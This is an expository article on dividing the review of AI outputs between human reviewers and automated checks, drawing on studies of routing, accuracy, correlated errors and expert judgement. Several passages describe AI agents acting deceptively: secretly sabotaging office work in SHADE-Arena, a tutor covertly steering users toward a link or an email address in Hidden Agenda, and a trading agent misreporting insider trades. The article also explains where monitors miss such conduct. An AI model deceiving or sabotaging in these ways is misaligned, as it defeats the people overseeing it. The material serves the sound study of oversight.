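# Dividing the review of AI outputs between people and automated checks

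## Human reviewers, automated checks and the choice between them

Organisations that build or use AI systems rely on automated checks and human reviewers to find out whether the systems' outputs are true and safe. An automated check is software, often a language model, that judges an AI output or action without a person. A reviewer is a person who makes the same kind of judgement. AI systems produce far more than reviewers can read, so software checks most of it and only a small part reaches a person. Researchers study in which cases a person's verdict is more or less accurate than the software's, and how to allocate a limited number of reviews accordingly.

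*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study in which people and an automated check rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini assistant. A representative sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, said of phosphorus and nitrogen, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." A language model can rate such a sentence in seconds, while the people, working without AI help, rated 25.2 sentences an hour, or about one every 2.4 minutes. The automated check was right 87.7% of the time, and individual human ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Using both still gave the best results, because people did better than the check on a minority of sentences.

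### Where review happens

People and automated checks review AI outputs during training, evaluation and deployment. In training, developers use verdicts on a model's outputs as feedback, and the model learns to produce more of whatever the reviewers or checks approved. If a reviewer falls for a persuasive falsehood, training can therefore teach the model to produce more falsehoods like it. In evaluation, developers or outside testers score a system to decide whether it is fit for release. In deployment, reviewers or checks monitor systems that are in use, including agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running code or sending messages. A wrong verdict at this stage either lets a harmful action through or holds up a harmless one.

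Reviewing AI outputs can involve very different kinds of judgement. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,957 items on which both people and models make mistakes. Their raters checked facts, looked for deception in transcripts, judged whether an agent's plan was unsafe, and guessed which of two replies a user had preferred.

Human time is the scarce resource in review. At the pace Jain and colleagues measured, one person would need 76 hours to go through their 1,918 sentences once, and they budgeted 800 hours of rating to get several opinions on each. In a later round, they used only sentences on which the automated check had been less sure, mostly with AI material on the screen, and the pace fell from about 25 sentences an hour to 14.2. A company can double its automated checks by buying more computing, but finding twice as many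 competent reviewers is harder. Shi and colleagues argue that the reviewers' job is also growing, because each generation of models produces longer and more complex outputs.

### The basic measures

A study judges a reviewer or a check against a reference label, the answer it treats as correct. Three raters from a pool trained in fact-checking labeled each Gemini sentence, and the majority label became the reference. These reference labels were therefore also human judgments, from people with more training than the reviewers being tested. Labels contain errors. Shi and colleagues required the labels in their datasets to be at least 90% accurate, so a flawless reviewer would score only about 90% on a dataset that just met this requirement.

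Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reference label, and it depends partly on how uncertain answers are scored. Jain and colleagues let reviewers answer that they could not confidently assess a sentence, and counted that answer as wrong. Their automated check always answered "accurate" or "inaccurate", so it could not lose accuracy in this way.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake, false positives (acceptable outputs that a check flags) and false negatives (bad outputs that it passes). How much each contributes depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 are harmful. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions produces 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. A reviewer who reads the flagged actions will find that about one in twelve is harmful. Software that never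 flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate on the same actions, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when harm is rare.

Confidence is a number meant to express how likely a verdict is to be right. Jain and colleagues ran their check 50 times on the same sentence, discarded runs in the wrong format, and used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the most common answer as the confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches actual accuracy; if a check is perfectly calibrated, verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well a score separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A check can have one property without the other. For example, a check that gives every verdict 80%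 confidence and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help in deciding which cases a person should see.

Studies often ask several reviewers about the same case and take the majority vote. In the Gemini study, which averaged 5.5 ratings per sentence, voting raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. Five reviewers who were each right 75% of the time on every sentence, and who made mistakes independently, would reach about 90% by majority vote. The smaller gain suggests that people tend to get the same sentences wrong, and extra votes do little to correct those errors.

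The number of reviewers per question can also distort comparisons. Shi and colleagues noticed that, on one dataset, leftover ratings from an earlier stage had given each question about 7.3 votes from unassisted reviewers, compared with about 3.2 from reviewers with AI help. The unassisted group looked better only because more people were voting, so the researchers removed the extra ratings.

### Routing and assistance

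People and software can be combined in two ways, through routing or assistance. Routing, which some papers call hybridisation, means choosing case by case whether the human or the automated verdict counts, without changing either verdict. For the sentence about algae, a router might accept the check's rating if the check's confidence is high and otherwise send the sentence to a reviewer. When the automated system hands a case to a person instead of deciding it, this is called deferral. Assistance gives reviewers AI material, such as search results, an explanation or a suggested verdict, before they decide, so it can change their verdict.

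Routing and assistance have different limits. Even an oracle router, an imaginary router that always picks a correct verdict when either the reviewer or the check has one, fails on every case where both are wrong. Assistance may correct some of those cases, since a reviewer with a good source can reach an answer that neither the reviewer nor the check would have reached alone. But assistance can also lead a reviewer to get a case wrong that they would have got right unaided. When this happens because the reviewer followed the AI's verdict, it is called over-reliance.

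The timing of the choice complicates routing. Shi and colleagues tested their routing rules after collecting human answers to every item, so some of the rules could use the reviewer's stated confidence as well as the model's. An organisation that routes cases to save reviewers' time has to choose with less information, before anyone has read the case.

### Why a review can lower accuracy

It is tempting to think of human review as a safeguard that can only help. But when the reviewer's verdict is final, a review replaces one fallible verdict with another. Over any batch of cases,

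change in accuracy = opportunity − override risk,

where the opportunity is the share of cases in which the human is right and the check is wrong, and the override risk is the share in which the human is wrong and the check is right. Cases in which both are right or both are wrong make no difference.

On the Gemini sentences, human review improved accuracy where the automated check had low confidence, but would have reduced it elsewhere. On the 280 sentences where the check's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the check was right 60.5% of the time and the reviewers' majority vote 71.3% of the time, so letting the people decide gained about 30 correct verdicts. On the other 1,638 sentences, the study's totals imply an accuracy of about 92% for the check and 82% for the people, so letting the people decide those as well would have lost about 166 correct verdicts. Across all the sentences, the check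 alone was 87.7% accurate. Human review of the 280 raised accuracy to 89.3%, while human review of everything would have cut it to 80.6%.

A combination of two sources has complementarity if it is more accurate than the better source alone. Here that baseline was the check, at 87.7%, and the combination beat it by 1.6 percentage points. This margin may be somewhat overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the result. In the wider set of tasks that Shi and colleagues tried, routing was on average little more accurate than the better single source.

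### Where the idea comes from

Letting a machine decline to answer is an old idea in pattern recognition. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived the best rule for rejecting an input instead of classifying it, and worked out how the error rate relates to the rejection rate. Later research kept the basic scheme and refined the reasons for rejecting. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues survey this work and distinguish ambiguity, where the model cannot determine the right answer from the information it has, from novelty, where the case is too unlike its training examples.

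In selective classification, the user sets an acceptable error rate and the software rejects as many cases as it must to stay within it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this to image recognition. On a standard test, the method guaranteed a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while the software answered almost 60% of the cases. An answer counted as right if the true label was among the software's top five guesses. The method does not model what happens to the rejected cases.

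A person usually has to decide those cases, and that person has weak spots too. Learning to defer takes those weak spots into account. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* with a medical example. A model is unreliable on a type of melanoma that lacks pigment, so under the older scheme it passes such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on that type, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proved that the older scheme is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same on every input. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) then gave a method for training software on samples of an expert's decisions so that it defers when the expert is more likely to be right. One of the paper's motivating examples was content moderation, where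 software removes the obvious violations and human moderators screen the rest.

These machine-learning papers are best read as history. They supplied the framework, but their experiments used conventional classifiers, often with simulated experts, rather than language models that check other language models' work. They also treat the human's skill as fixed, but Jain and colleagues found that it changes with practice and with what the interface shows.

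Current work on amplified oversight uses AI to help people supervise AI, including systems that outperform people in some domain. Many researchers call this "scalable oversight", though that term can also mean reviewing a very large number of outputs. Dividing reviews between people and software involves both the difficulty of supervising capable AI and the volume of outputs.

### Reasons to keep people other than accuracy

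The answers to some questions depend entirely on what people want. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on matters of human preference, and that because values keep changing, an AI system cannot determine what people would want in a wholly new situation without asking them. The argument seems right for people judging their own preferences. It is weaker for a paid reviewer who has to guess someone else's, as the raters in one of Shi and colleagues' tasks did, because such a reviewer can be wrong just as software can.

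Accountability is a separate reason to use human reviewers. A person can explain a decision, answer for it and lose a job over it. The law is also moving towards human oversight. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them and override or reverse their outputs. Jain and colleagues add that societies have long experience of guarding important decisions against dishonest people, but very little of guarding them against an AI system that might sabotage the checking.

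An automated check can also share blind spots with the system it checks. An average accuracy figure can hide this, because a check may score well overall and still fail on exactly the outputs that the other system gets wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had language models judge other models' answers without seeing the solutions. One Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across model families, judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

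Better models do not seem to prevent shared errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlapped more among the more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Adding more judges helps less than it appears to. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. They found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models they evaluated. Using a different type of software may not prevent shared errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a "decision model", a cheaper and faster kind of automated judge. Some of that overlap may come from the labels, since the human raters could have followed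 an unstated convention that all the judges missed.

People have blind spots too, but they share fewer of them with models than models share with each other. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, against 0.60 between two models from different companies. A human reviewer may therefore notice a failure that several automated checks have all missed, which is useful even where the checks are more accurate on average. From here on, though, "better" verdicts are those that match the reference label more often, unless the text names another standard.

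## How often people are right when the check is wrong

The share of cases in which the reviewer is right and the check is wrong depends on how much their mistakes overlap, so overall accuracy figures aren't enough to calculate it. Suppose a check and a reviewer are each right on 65 cases out of 100. If they fail on the same 35 cases, choosing between their verdicts doesn't help. If the reviewer is instead right on all 35 cases the check gets wrong, one of them always has the correct answer. To find where a real pair falls between these extremes, researchers collect both verdicts on the same cases and count the mistakes they share.

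### The two-by-two table

Every case with two verdicts falls into one of four cells. Shi and colleagues compared committees of three people, working without AI help, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Across all 3,957 items, the cells came out like this:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (override risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
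| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

An oracle router fails only where both are wrong, so its accuracy is the sum of the other three cells. Sonnet's accuracy already covers two of them, which gives

oracle accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%.

Starting from the people leads to the same figure: 62.5% plus the override risk of 15.5% is also 78.0%. The oracle therefore beats the check by the opportunity and beats the people by the override risk. Its gain over the better single source is the smaller of these two margins:

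oracle gain = min(opportunity, override risk) = 12.7 percentage points.

A low override risk can limit the gain from combining people and the check. If people were rarely wrong where the check was right, they would already be nearly as accurate as the oracle, and there would be little reason to consult the check. Combining the two can help most when they are about equally accurate and fail on different cases.

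People were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong and on about 76% of those it got right, so items that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of Sonnet's errors, which is their overall accuracy, and the opportunity would have been 21.7%. Shi and colleagues measure the overlap as "excess joint error", the share of items that both get wrong minus the share expected by chance. Here it is 22.0% − (37.5% × 34.7%), or about 9 percentage points. With both accuracies held fixed, each extra point of overlap lowers both the opportunity and the override risk by one point.

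Sonnet's mistakes overlap even more with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the other model in the study, than with people's. As a result, on the 3,163 items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, an oracle choosing between the two models would be right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for one choosing between people and one of the models. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing who or what should give a second opinion on Sonnet's verdicts.

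### Results by task

The study recruited its 416 raters through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, from a pool with experience of AI rating work. They made 35,613 judgements, some with AI help. The committee's answer was the most common of three people's answers, and each model's answer was the most common of five attempts.

The models answered the same questions as the people, so they stand in for automated checks. Some of the tasks, such as deciding whether a message is deceptive, resemble real review. FACTS differs from review because it involves answering a factual question, not judging someone else's answer. The table gives the results on the test items. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies of Sonnet, the people and the oracle router.

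| Dataset and task | Items | Sonnet right | People right | Opportunity | Override risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench: mark possible answers to a question about a culture as true or false | 1,227 | 73% | 71% | 11% | 13% |
| SafeAgentBench: should a household robot carry out a task or refuse? | 511 | 78% | 85% | 10% | 4% |
| Attune: which of two replies did a user prefer? | 412 | 53% | 46% | 17% | 24% |
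| Liars' Bench: is an AI assistant's last message deceptive? | 371 | 47% | 47% | 15% | 15% |
| FACTS: answer a factual question | 240 | 81% | 80% | 10% | 11% |
| BBEH-Safety: puzzles about logic, causes and humour | 238 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 21% |
| SHADE-Arena: did an AI agent behave suspiciously? | 106 | 69% | about 60% | 16% | about 24% |
| Difference Awareness: when does law or medicine call for treating groups differently? | 58 | 84% | 38% | 7% | 53% |

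People clearly outperformed Sonnet only on SafeAgentBench. All the unassisted answers to that dataset came from 11 people, so the lead may reflect those individuals as much as human judgement in general. On Difference Awareness, where 13 people answered, the committees were right on 4 items that Sonnet got wrong and wrong on 31 that it got right. Shi and colleagues built those questions from legislation and medical sources, which few lay people know well.

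The number of reviewers also matters. On CulturalBench, individual raters were right 60% of the time and committees 71%. With one reviewer per item instead of three, the opportunity on that dataset falls only from 11% to 9%, but the override risk rises from 13% to 22%. The extra reviewers helped mostly by stopping each other from overturning correct verdicts.

An organisation cannot use these percentages to estimate how often its own check will fail, because Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which models fail. They reviewed more than forty candidate datasets, ran a screening model on a sample of the promising ones, and aimed to keep only those on which it scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code because the model was right 95.8% of the time. The opportunity cannot exceed the check's error rate, so on that task it could have been at most 4.2%.

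Attune and Liars' Bench make up a quarter of the test items and account for about a third of the opportunity. Both offer a choice of two answers, and people and Sonnet scored close to chance on them. This is a problem because the measure counts lucky guesses as opportunity. If a person and Sonnet each guessed independently at random, the opportunity would be 25%, the override risk 25% and the oracle accuracy 75%. Some of the 17% opportunity on Attune is probably luck, and no real router can tell in advance which guesses will be right.

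On Liars' Bench, by contrast, the people and Sonnet agreed on about 70% of the messages, far more than if both had guessed at random, but their shared answer was wrong more often than right. Perhaps the labels follow a definition of deception that neither the people nor Sonnet used.

### A study in which the model was well ahead

Five months earlier, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues had reported a smaller opportunity in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering factual questions, specialist knowledge, long documents and deception detection. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered each item 20 times. About 420 lay people recruited through Prolific gave three to five answers per item. Xu and colleagues left 300 simple factual questions out of the main comparison because the model got 98.3% of them right.

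On the 952 test items that remained, the model's majority answer was right 68.9% of the time and the people's 49.9%, a gap of 19 points. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items (the opportunity). Adding the 19-point gap gives the share where the model was right and people wrong (the override risk), about 28%. Handing every item to the people would therefore have replaced about three correct verdicts with wrong ones for each error it corrected. People were right on roughly 29% of the model's errors, compared with 36.7% in the later study.

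The two teams chose their tasks differently, so the rise from 8.9% to 12.7% does not establish a trend. Xu and colleagues looked for datasets with evidence that AI substantially outperformed lay people on many of the items, while Shi and colleagues wanted tasks on which both made mistakes. Those choices partly explain why the gap between AI and people was wide in the earlier study and narrow in the later one, however the models changed in between. The estimated oracle accuracies are almost the same, at about 78% in both studies.

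People scored furthest below the model on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning problems (30% against 62%), and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (44% against 68%). They scored higher than the model on only one dataset, Hidden Agenda (83.3% against 81.7%), a difference of one transcript out of 60. Both scored below 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, so a low score for the model doesn't indicate that people will do better.

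Some of the human answers may also have drawn on AI, because participants could use the internet and AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. Anyone who consulted a chatbot would probably have picked up some of the errors that models share, which would have reduced the measured opportunity.

Results for a single domain can differ greatly between studies, as they did for SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent does office work and may be pursuing a harmful side task. Both teams used 106 transcripts from it. Committees were right on 42% of the 64 transcripts in Xu and colleagues' test set and on about 60% of the 106 in the later study. A company deciding whether to have people do this kind of review would draw opposite conclusions from the two figures.

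### Which cases people get right

To find where the opportunity lies, both teams read the items on which people and models disagreed. In FACTS, Xu and colleagues found that all 12 questions that only the people got right needed a single search, for example "What is the oldest film produced by Catherine Deneuve?" The model did better on questions that chain several facts together, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born.

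In Hidden Agenda, an AI tutor chats with a user while secretly trying to get the user to click a suspicious link, run some code or find a researcher's email address. People caught social manipulation that the checking model missed, such as the tutor gradually steering the conversation towards the email address. They missed technical threats that the model caught, such as suspicious links presented as learning resources. The two sets of errors barely overlapped.

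The SHADE-Arena transcripts followed a similar pattern. People noticed conduct that resembles everyday fraud, including social media manipulation and emails with inappropriate content. The model detected sabotage inside routine work, such as allocating the wrong amount of funds. A reader can find this kind of sabotage only by comparing each action with the instructions. The model's judgments differed from people's on 60% of these transcripts.

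A plausible explanation is that people draw on experience of other people, while models are better at working through long and tedious material, but the evidence for this is thin. Each of the other datasets had only 5 to 14 items that people got right and the model got wrong. The examples there fit the explanation, since people caught lies about well-known facts and the model found exact durations in long stories. However, the researchers described these patterns after seeing the results. When Shi and colleagues wrote the patterns into instructions for a router and tried it on their own datasets, the router was on average about one point less accurate than the AI alone.

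They read through the disagreements and found that three of Sonnet's tendencies account for nearly half of the roughly 380 test items on which only the people were right.

- Sonnet accepted 48 unsafe household tasks that people correctly refused, while the reverse happened twice. People were more cautious in general, and they also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted.
- Liars' Bench includes reports that a simulated trading agent sends to its manager after receiving insider tips. Sonnet called 31 honest reports deceptive where people did not, and people made the opposite mistake on two. Sonnet also caught four deceptive reports that people missed.
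- In CulturalBench, several of the proposed answers to a question may be true, but 1,141 of the 1,227 questions have exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right in 96 disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 and people in 20.

The CulturalBench habit matters even more for Gemini, where it accounts for 187 of the 418 items that people alone got right. People may have done better on these because they expected one right answer, as in a quiz, and not because they knew more about the cultures. A developer could tell the model that each question has one right answer, which might remove much of the advantage of having people review these items. Better instructions may also help with the insider-trading reports, where Sonnet seems to call messages deceptive too readily. Before hiring reviewers to correct a check,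 it makes sense to read a sample of its errors and see whether better instructions would remove them.

Attune is harder to interpret. When people and Sonnet disagreed on pairs of nearly identical replies, people matched the original user's preference 42 times and Sonnet 25 times. On the other pairs, Sonnet matched it 75 times and people 28 times. In one of the close pairs, a user asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. Both replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The original user and all three unassisted raters preferred that reply, while both models chose the other. Neither the raters nor the models could see the earlier conversation, which might have explained the mention of a movie.

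Some of the reference labels are debatable too. In one insider-trading case, the agent bought shares after repeated tips about a merger. It then told its manager that it had "not acted directly on the insider information", though it had considered the possibility. The dataset labels this report honest because it discloses the tip. The three unassisted raters agreed with the label, but both models called the report deceptive. A compliance officer might well agree with the models, but the case still counts towards the opportunity because the people matched the label and the models didn't.

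The SHADE-Arena labels have a more systematic weakness. Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive if the agent completed its harmful side task and as innocent if it did not, so an agent that tries and fails can be counted as innocent. Shi and colleagues found a transcript labeled innocent in which the agent had sent out data it should not have, so the model's description was correct. Such errors can make the opportunity look larger or smaller than it is. The study's accepted rate of wrong labels, 10%, is not much less than the whole opportunity of 12.7%.

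### Expert reviewers

Both studies relied on lay people, and Xu and colleagues warn that the results might differ with experts, especially on questions that need specialist knowledge. The best evidence on expert judgement in AI safety comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can tell which research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

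The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly preferred one to the other. Claude Fable 5, the best model, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models ranged from about 41% upwards, and none was clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimated that human experts would be right 77% of the time, using scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the one whose preference counted as the right answer. A stricter comparison, limited to the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83%.

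If the estimate of 77% is right, the opportunity exceeds the override risk by 17 percentage points, the difference in accuracy, so it must be at least 17%. That margin in people's favour is larger than on any dataset in Shi and colleagues' study, but it is uncertain because, with so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points either way.

The 77% figure applies only to clear-cut cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the researcher who labelled it felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two at least two points apart. Before discussion, and across all pairs of proposals, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other discussion pair just 53% of the time, barely above chance. So one expert's opinion on an arbitrary pair of proposals is a poor predictor of another's. An organisation that wants to benefit from expert review would do well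 to ask experts how confident they are and let them talk to each other before they decide.

Part of the models' shortfall comes from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, which described a research problem. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts. Given its overall score, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, whose proposals shared a prompt. When the researchers removed the prompt from view, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

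A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to think. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent around ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and could not search the web. Fable 5 did do better with more effort, scoring 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. But general ability does not seem to be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

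Training a model on expert judgements may help more than general progress in AI. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes a small open model, Qwen3-14B, trained on scientists' ratings. The biology version picked the option that a scientist had rated higher 69% of the time for novelty and 62% for feasibility. Human reviewers agreed with each other 61% of the time, so the model predicted a scientist's preferences about as well as another scientist could. This match is rough at best, because the model's and the reviewers' percentages come from different sets of comparisons.

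In all of this work on expert preferences, experts supply the labels, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks on *TASTE* whenever it disagreed with them. *TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, instead scores research decisions on their results, so a model that designs better experiments than the experts can score above them. In their tests, people and models chose experiments under the same computing budget, and a coding agent carried them out. The 24 human experts had worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each first spent 4 to 16 hours studying the field. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt set the human standard.

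## Testing whether reviewers add information or noise

Accuracy figures show whether reviewers or the automated check are right more often, but not whether reviewers add information that the check lacks. Suppose a check gives 100 outputs the same passing score, and ten of them are bad. A reviewer reads all 100 and flags 20, including six of the bad ones. The reviewer is right 82 times and the check 90 times. But 30% of the flagged outputs are bad, compared with 5% of the rest, a difference the check's scores don't show. Letting this reviewer overrule the check would lower accuracy, but the flags would still help someone decide which outputs to examine more closely.

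A reviewer can also be accurate without adding any information to an automated check. For example, someone who agrees with an accurate check on 95 outputs out of 100 and guesses on the other five will score well. The guesses are noise, meaning variation in verdicts unrelated to the truth. Most methods for telling information from noise come from medicine and criminal justice, where researchers can often find out later what happened to the patients or defendants.

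### Swapping verdicts between similar cases

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical test for whether experts add information that an algorithm lacks. The test starts from the assumption that they add none, meaning that among cases with the same inputs, an expert's prediction is unrelated to the outcome. In symbols, Y ⫫ Ŷ | X, where Y is the outcome, Ŷ the expert's prediction and X the inputs available to the algorithm.

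1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction meant for the other.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data.
4. Repeat many times (the researchers used 1,000 repeats) and work out how often the shuffled predictions have fewer errors than the real ones, settling ties at random.

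The share from the last step is effectively the p-value, the probability that an expert with nothing to add would do at least this well by luck. With 1,000 repeats, it cannot fall below about 0.001.

Two patients have identical inputs, but only one turns out to need hospital care. A physician admits one and sends the other home. Swapping the two decisions adds two errors if the physician admitted the right patient and removes two if not. The swap doesn't change the number of errors when the physician makes the same decision for both patients or when both have the same outcome. All the evidence therefore comes from pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ.

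Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which hospitals calculate from nine items such as pulse and blood pressure. They treated a decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or go home and have to come back within 30 days.

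The physicians were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. Much of this gap reflects caution, since the physicians admitted 86% of patients and caught 99% of those who needed care, whereas the rule would have caught only 73%. The test also showed that the physicians had information the score lacked. In 500 pairs of patients who matched on all nine items, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 21 pairs and removed them in 2. Luck is a poor explanation (p < 0.001), since a fair coin tossed 23 times lands heads at least 21 times only about once in 30,000 attempts. The physicians may have used facts that the score leaves out, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners. No algorithm restricted to the nine items could fully replace that knowledge.

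The other 477 pairs provided no evidence either way. With only 100 pairs, the counts were 5 and 1 and the p-value was 0.061, so a small study could easily miss real expertise. A low p-value also doesn't mean that physicians should have the final say, because the test detects information but doesn't measure whether their decisions are better overall.

An organisation could run the test on an AI check by using the check's score as the input and pairing outputs with equal scores. A low p-value would then mean that reviewers notice something the score doesn't capture. But this is a weaker conclusion than the one about the hospital. Reviewers who read the same text as the language model may have no extra facts and may only interpret the text better, in which case a better check might find the same thing.

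### Groups that no available model can sort

Exact matches are rare in complicated data. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases within which no model of a chosen class can tell the outcomes apart. The class might be a list of eight existing programs, or every decision tree up to a certain size. Formally, a group S is indistinguishable if, for every model f in the class,

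|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α,

where α is a small number and the covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The next step is to fit a straight line within each group that predicts the outcome from the human verdict. The slope is Cov(Y, Ŷ) / Var(Ŷ), so it is zero wherever human verdicts have no linear relation to outcomes, and there the method ignores them. The researchers proved that within each group

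squared error with human input ≤ squared error of any model in the class − 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² + 2α.

This can make a mediocre reviewer useful. Suppose, for example, that the available checks pass every output in two groups and cannot sort the outputs within either group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 100 | 100 |
| Bad outputs | 40 | 10 |
| Outputs the reviewer flags | 40 | 40 |
| Bad outputs among those | 28 | 4 |
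| Accuracy of passing everything | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the reviewer | 76% | 58% |

Over both groups, the reviewer is right 67% of the time and the checks 75%. In group B, 10% of the flagged outputs are bad and so are 10% of the others, so the reviewer's verdicts there are noise. In group A, 70% of the flagged outputs are bad, compared with 20% of the others. The covariance there between the reviewer flagging an output and the output being bad is 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.12. The best a check can do in group A is to give every output a 40% chance of being bad, for a squared error of 0.24. By the formula, the squared error with the reviewer's help is at most about 0.182 (taking α as zero), and the actual figure is 0.18. Using the reviewer's verdicts in group A and the checks' in group B raises overall accuracy to 83%.

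Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried the method on 500 chest X-rays, with eight algorithms from a public competition and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better than the algorithms overall. But on 148 of the scans, all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung, so none could distinguish the patients who had one from those who didn't. The radiologists' verdicts on those scans still correlated with the reference label, and the researchers concluded that radiologists outperform the algorithms on nearly 30% of patients.

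That conclusion depends on the measure, a correlation coefficient that is zero for anyone who gives every scan the same answer. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not, so reporting a collapse every time was right 71.6% of the time. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 healthy patients but missed 17 collapsed lungs, for an accuracy of 72.3%. Another cleared 20 and missed 29, for 65.5%, and the third cleared 8 and missed 7, for 72.3%. The radiologists had information that the algorithms lacked, but letting them decide would barely have helped, and a hospital that considers a missed collapse worse than a false alarm might prefer the algorithms. The reference label was the majority view of five other radiologists, so some of the correlation may come from habits that radiologists share.

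In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The most accurate set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for a model using 33 features of each photograph. The model's scores divided the photographs into three bins, and people's guesses correlated with the outcome within each bin. This suggests people saw something in the photographs that decision trees of up to five levels could not extract from the features.

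Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, reanalyzed the data on the bleeding patients, sorting them into seven groups. Adding the physicians' decisions to the predictions lowered the mean squared error on 724 patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then considered policies that, for each group, admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician. One policy left the decision to physicians for only one group and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who didn't need hospital care, whereas the physicians had admitted 77.0%.

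That policy caught 97.4% of the patients who needed care, down from 99.7% and below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines for automated rules. Its results probably also overstate how well it would work, because the researchers compared 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients. Still, the physicians' knowledge seems to have been concentrated in one part of the caseload, which an average over all patients can hide.

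### When people and AI share evidence

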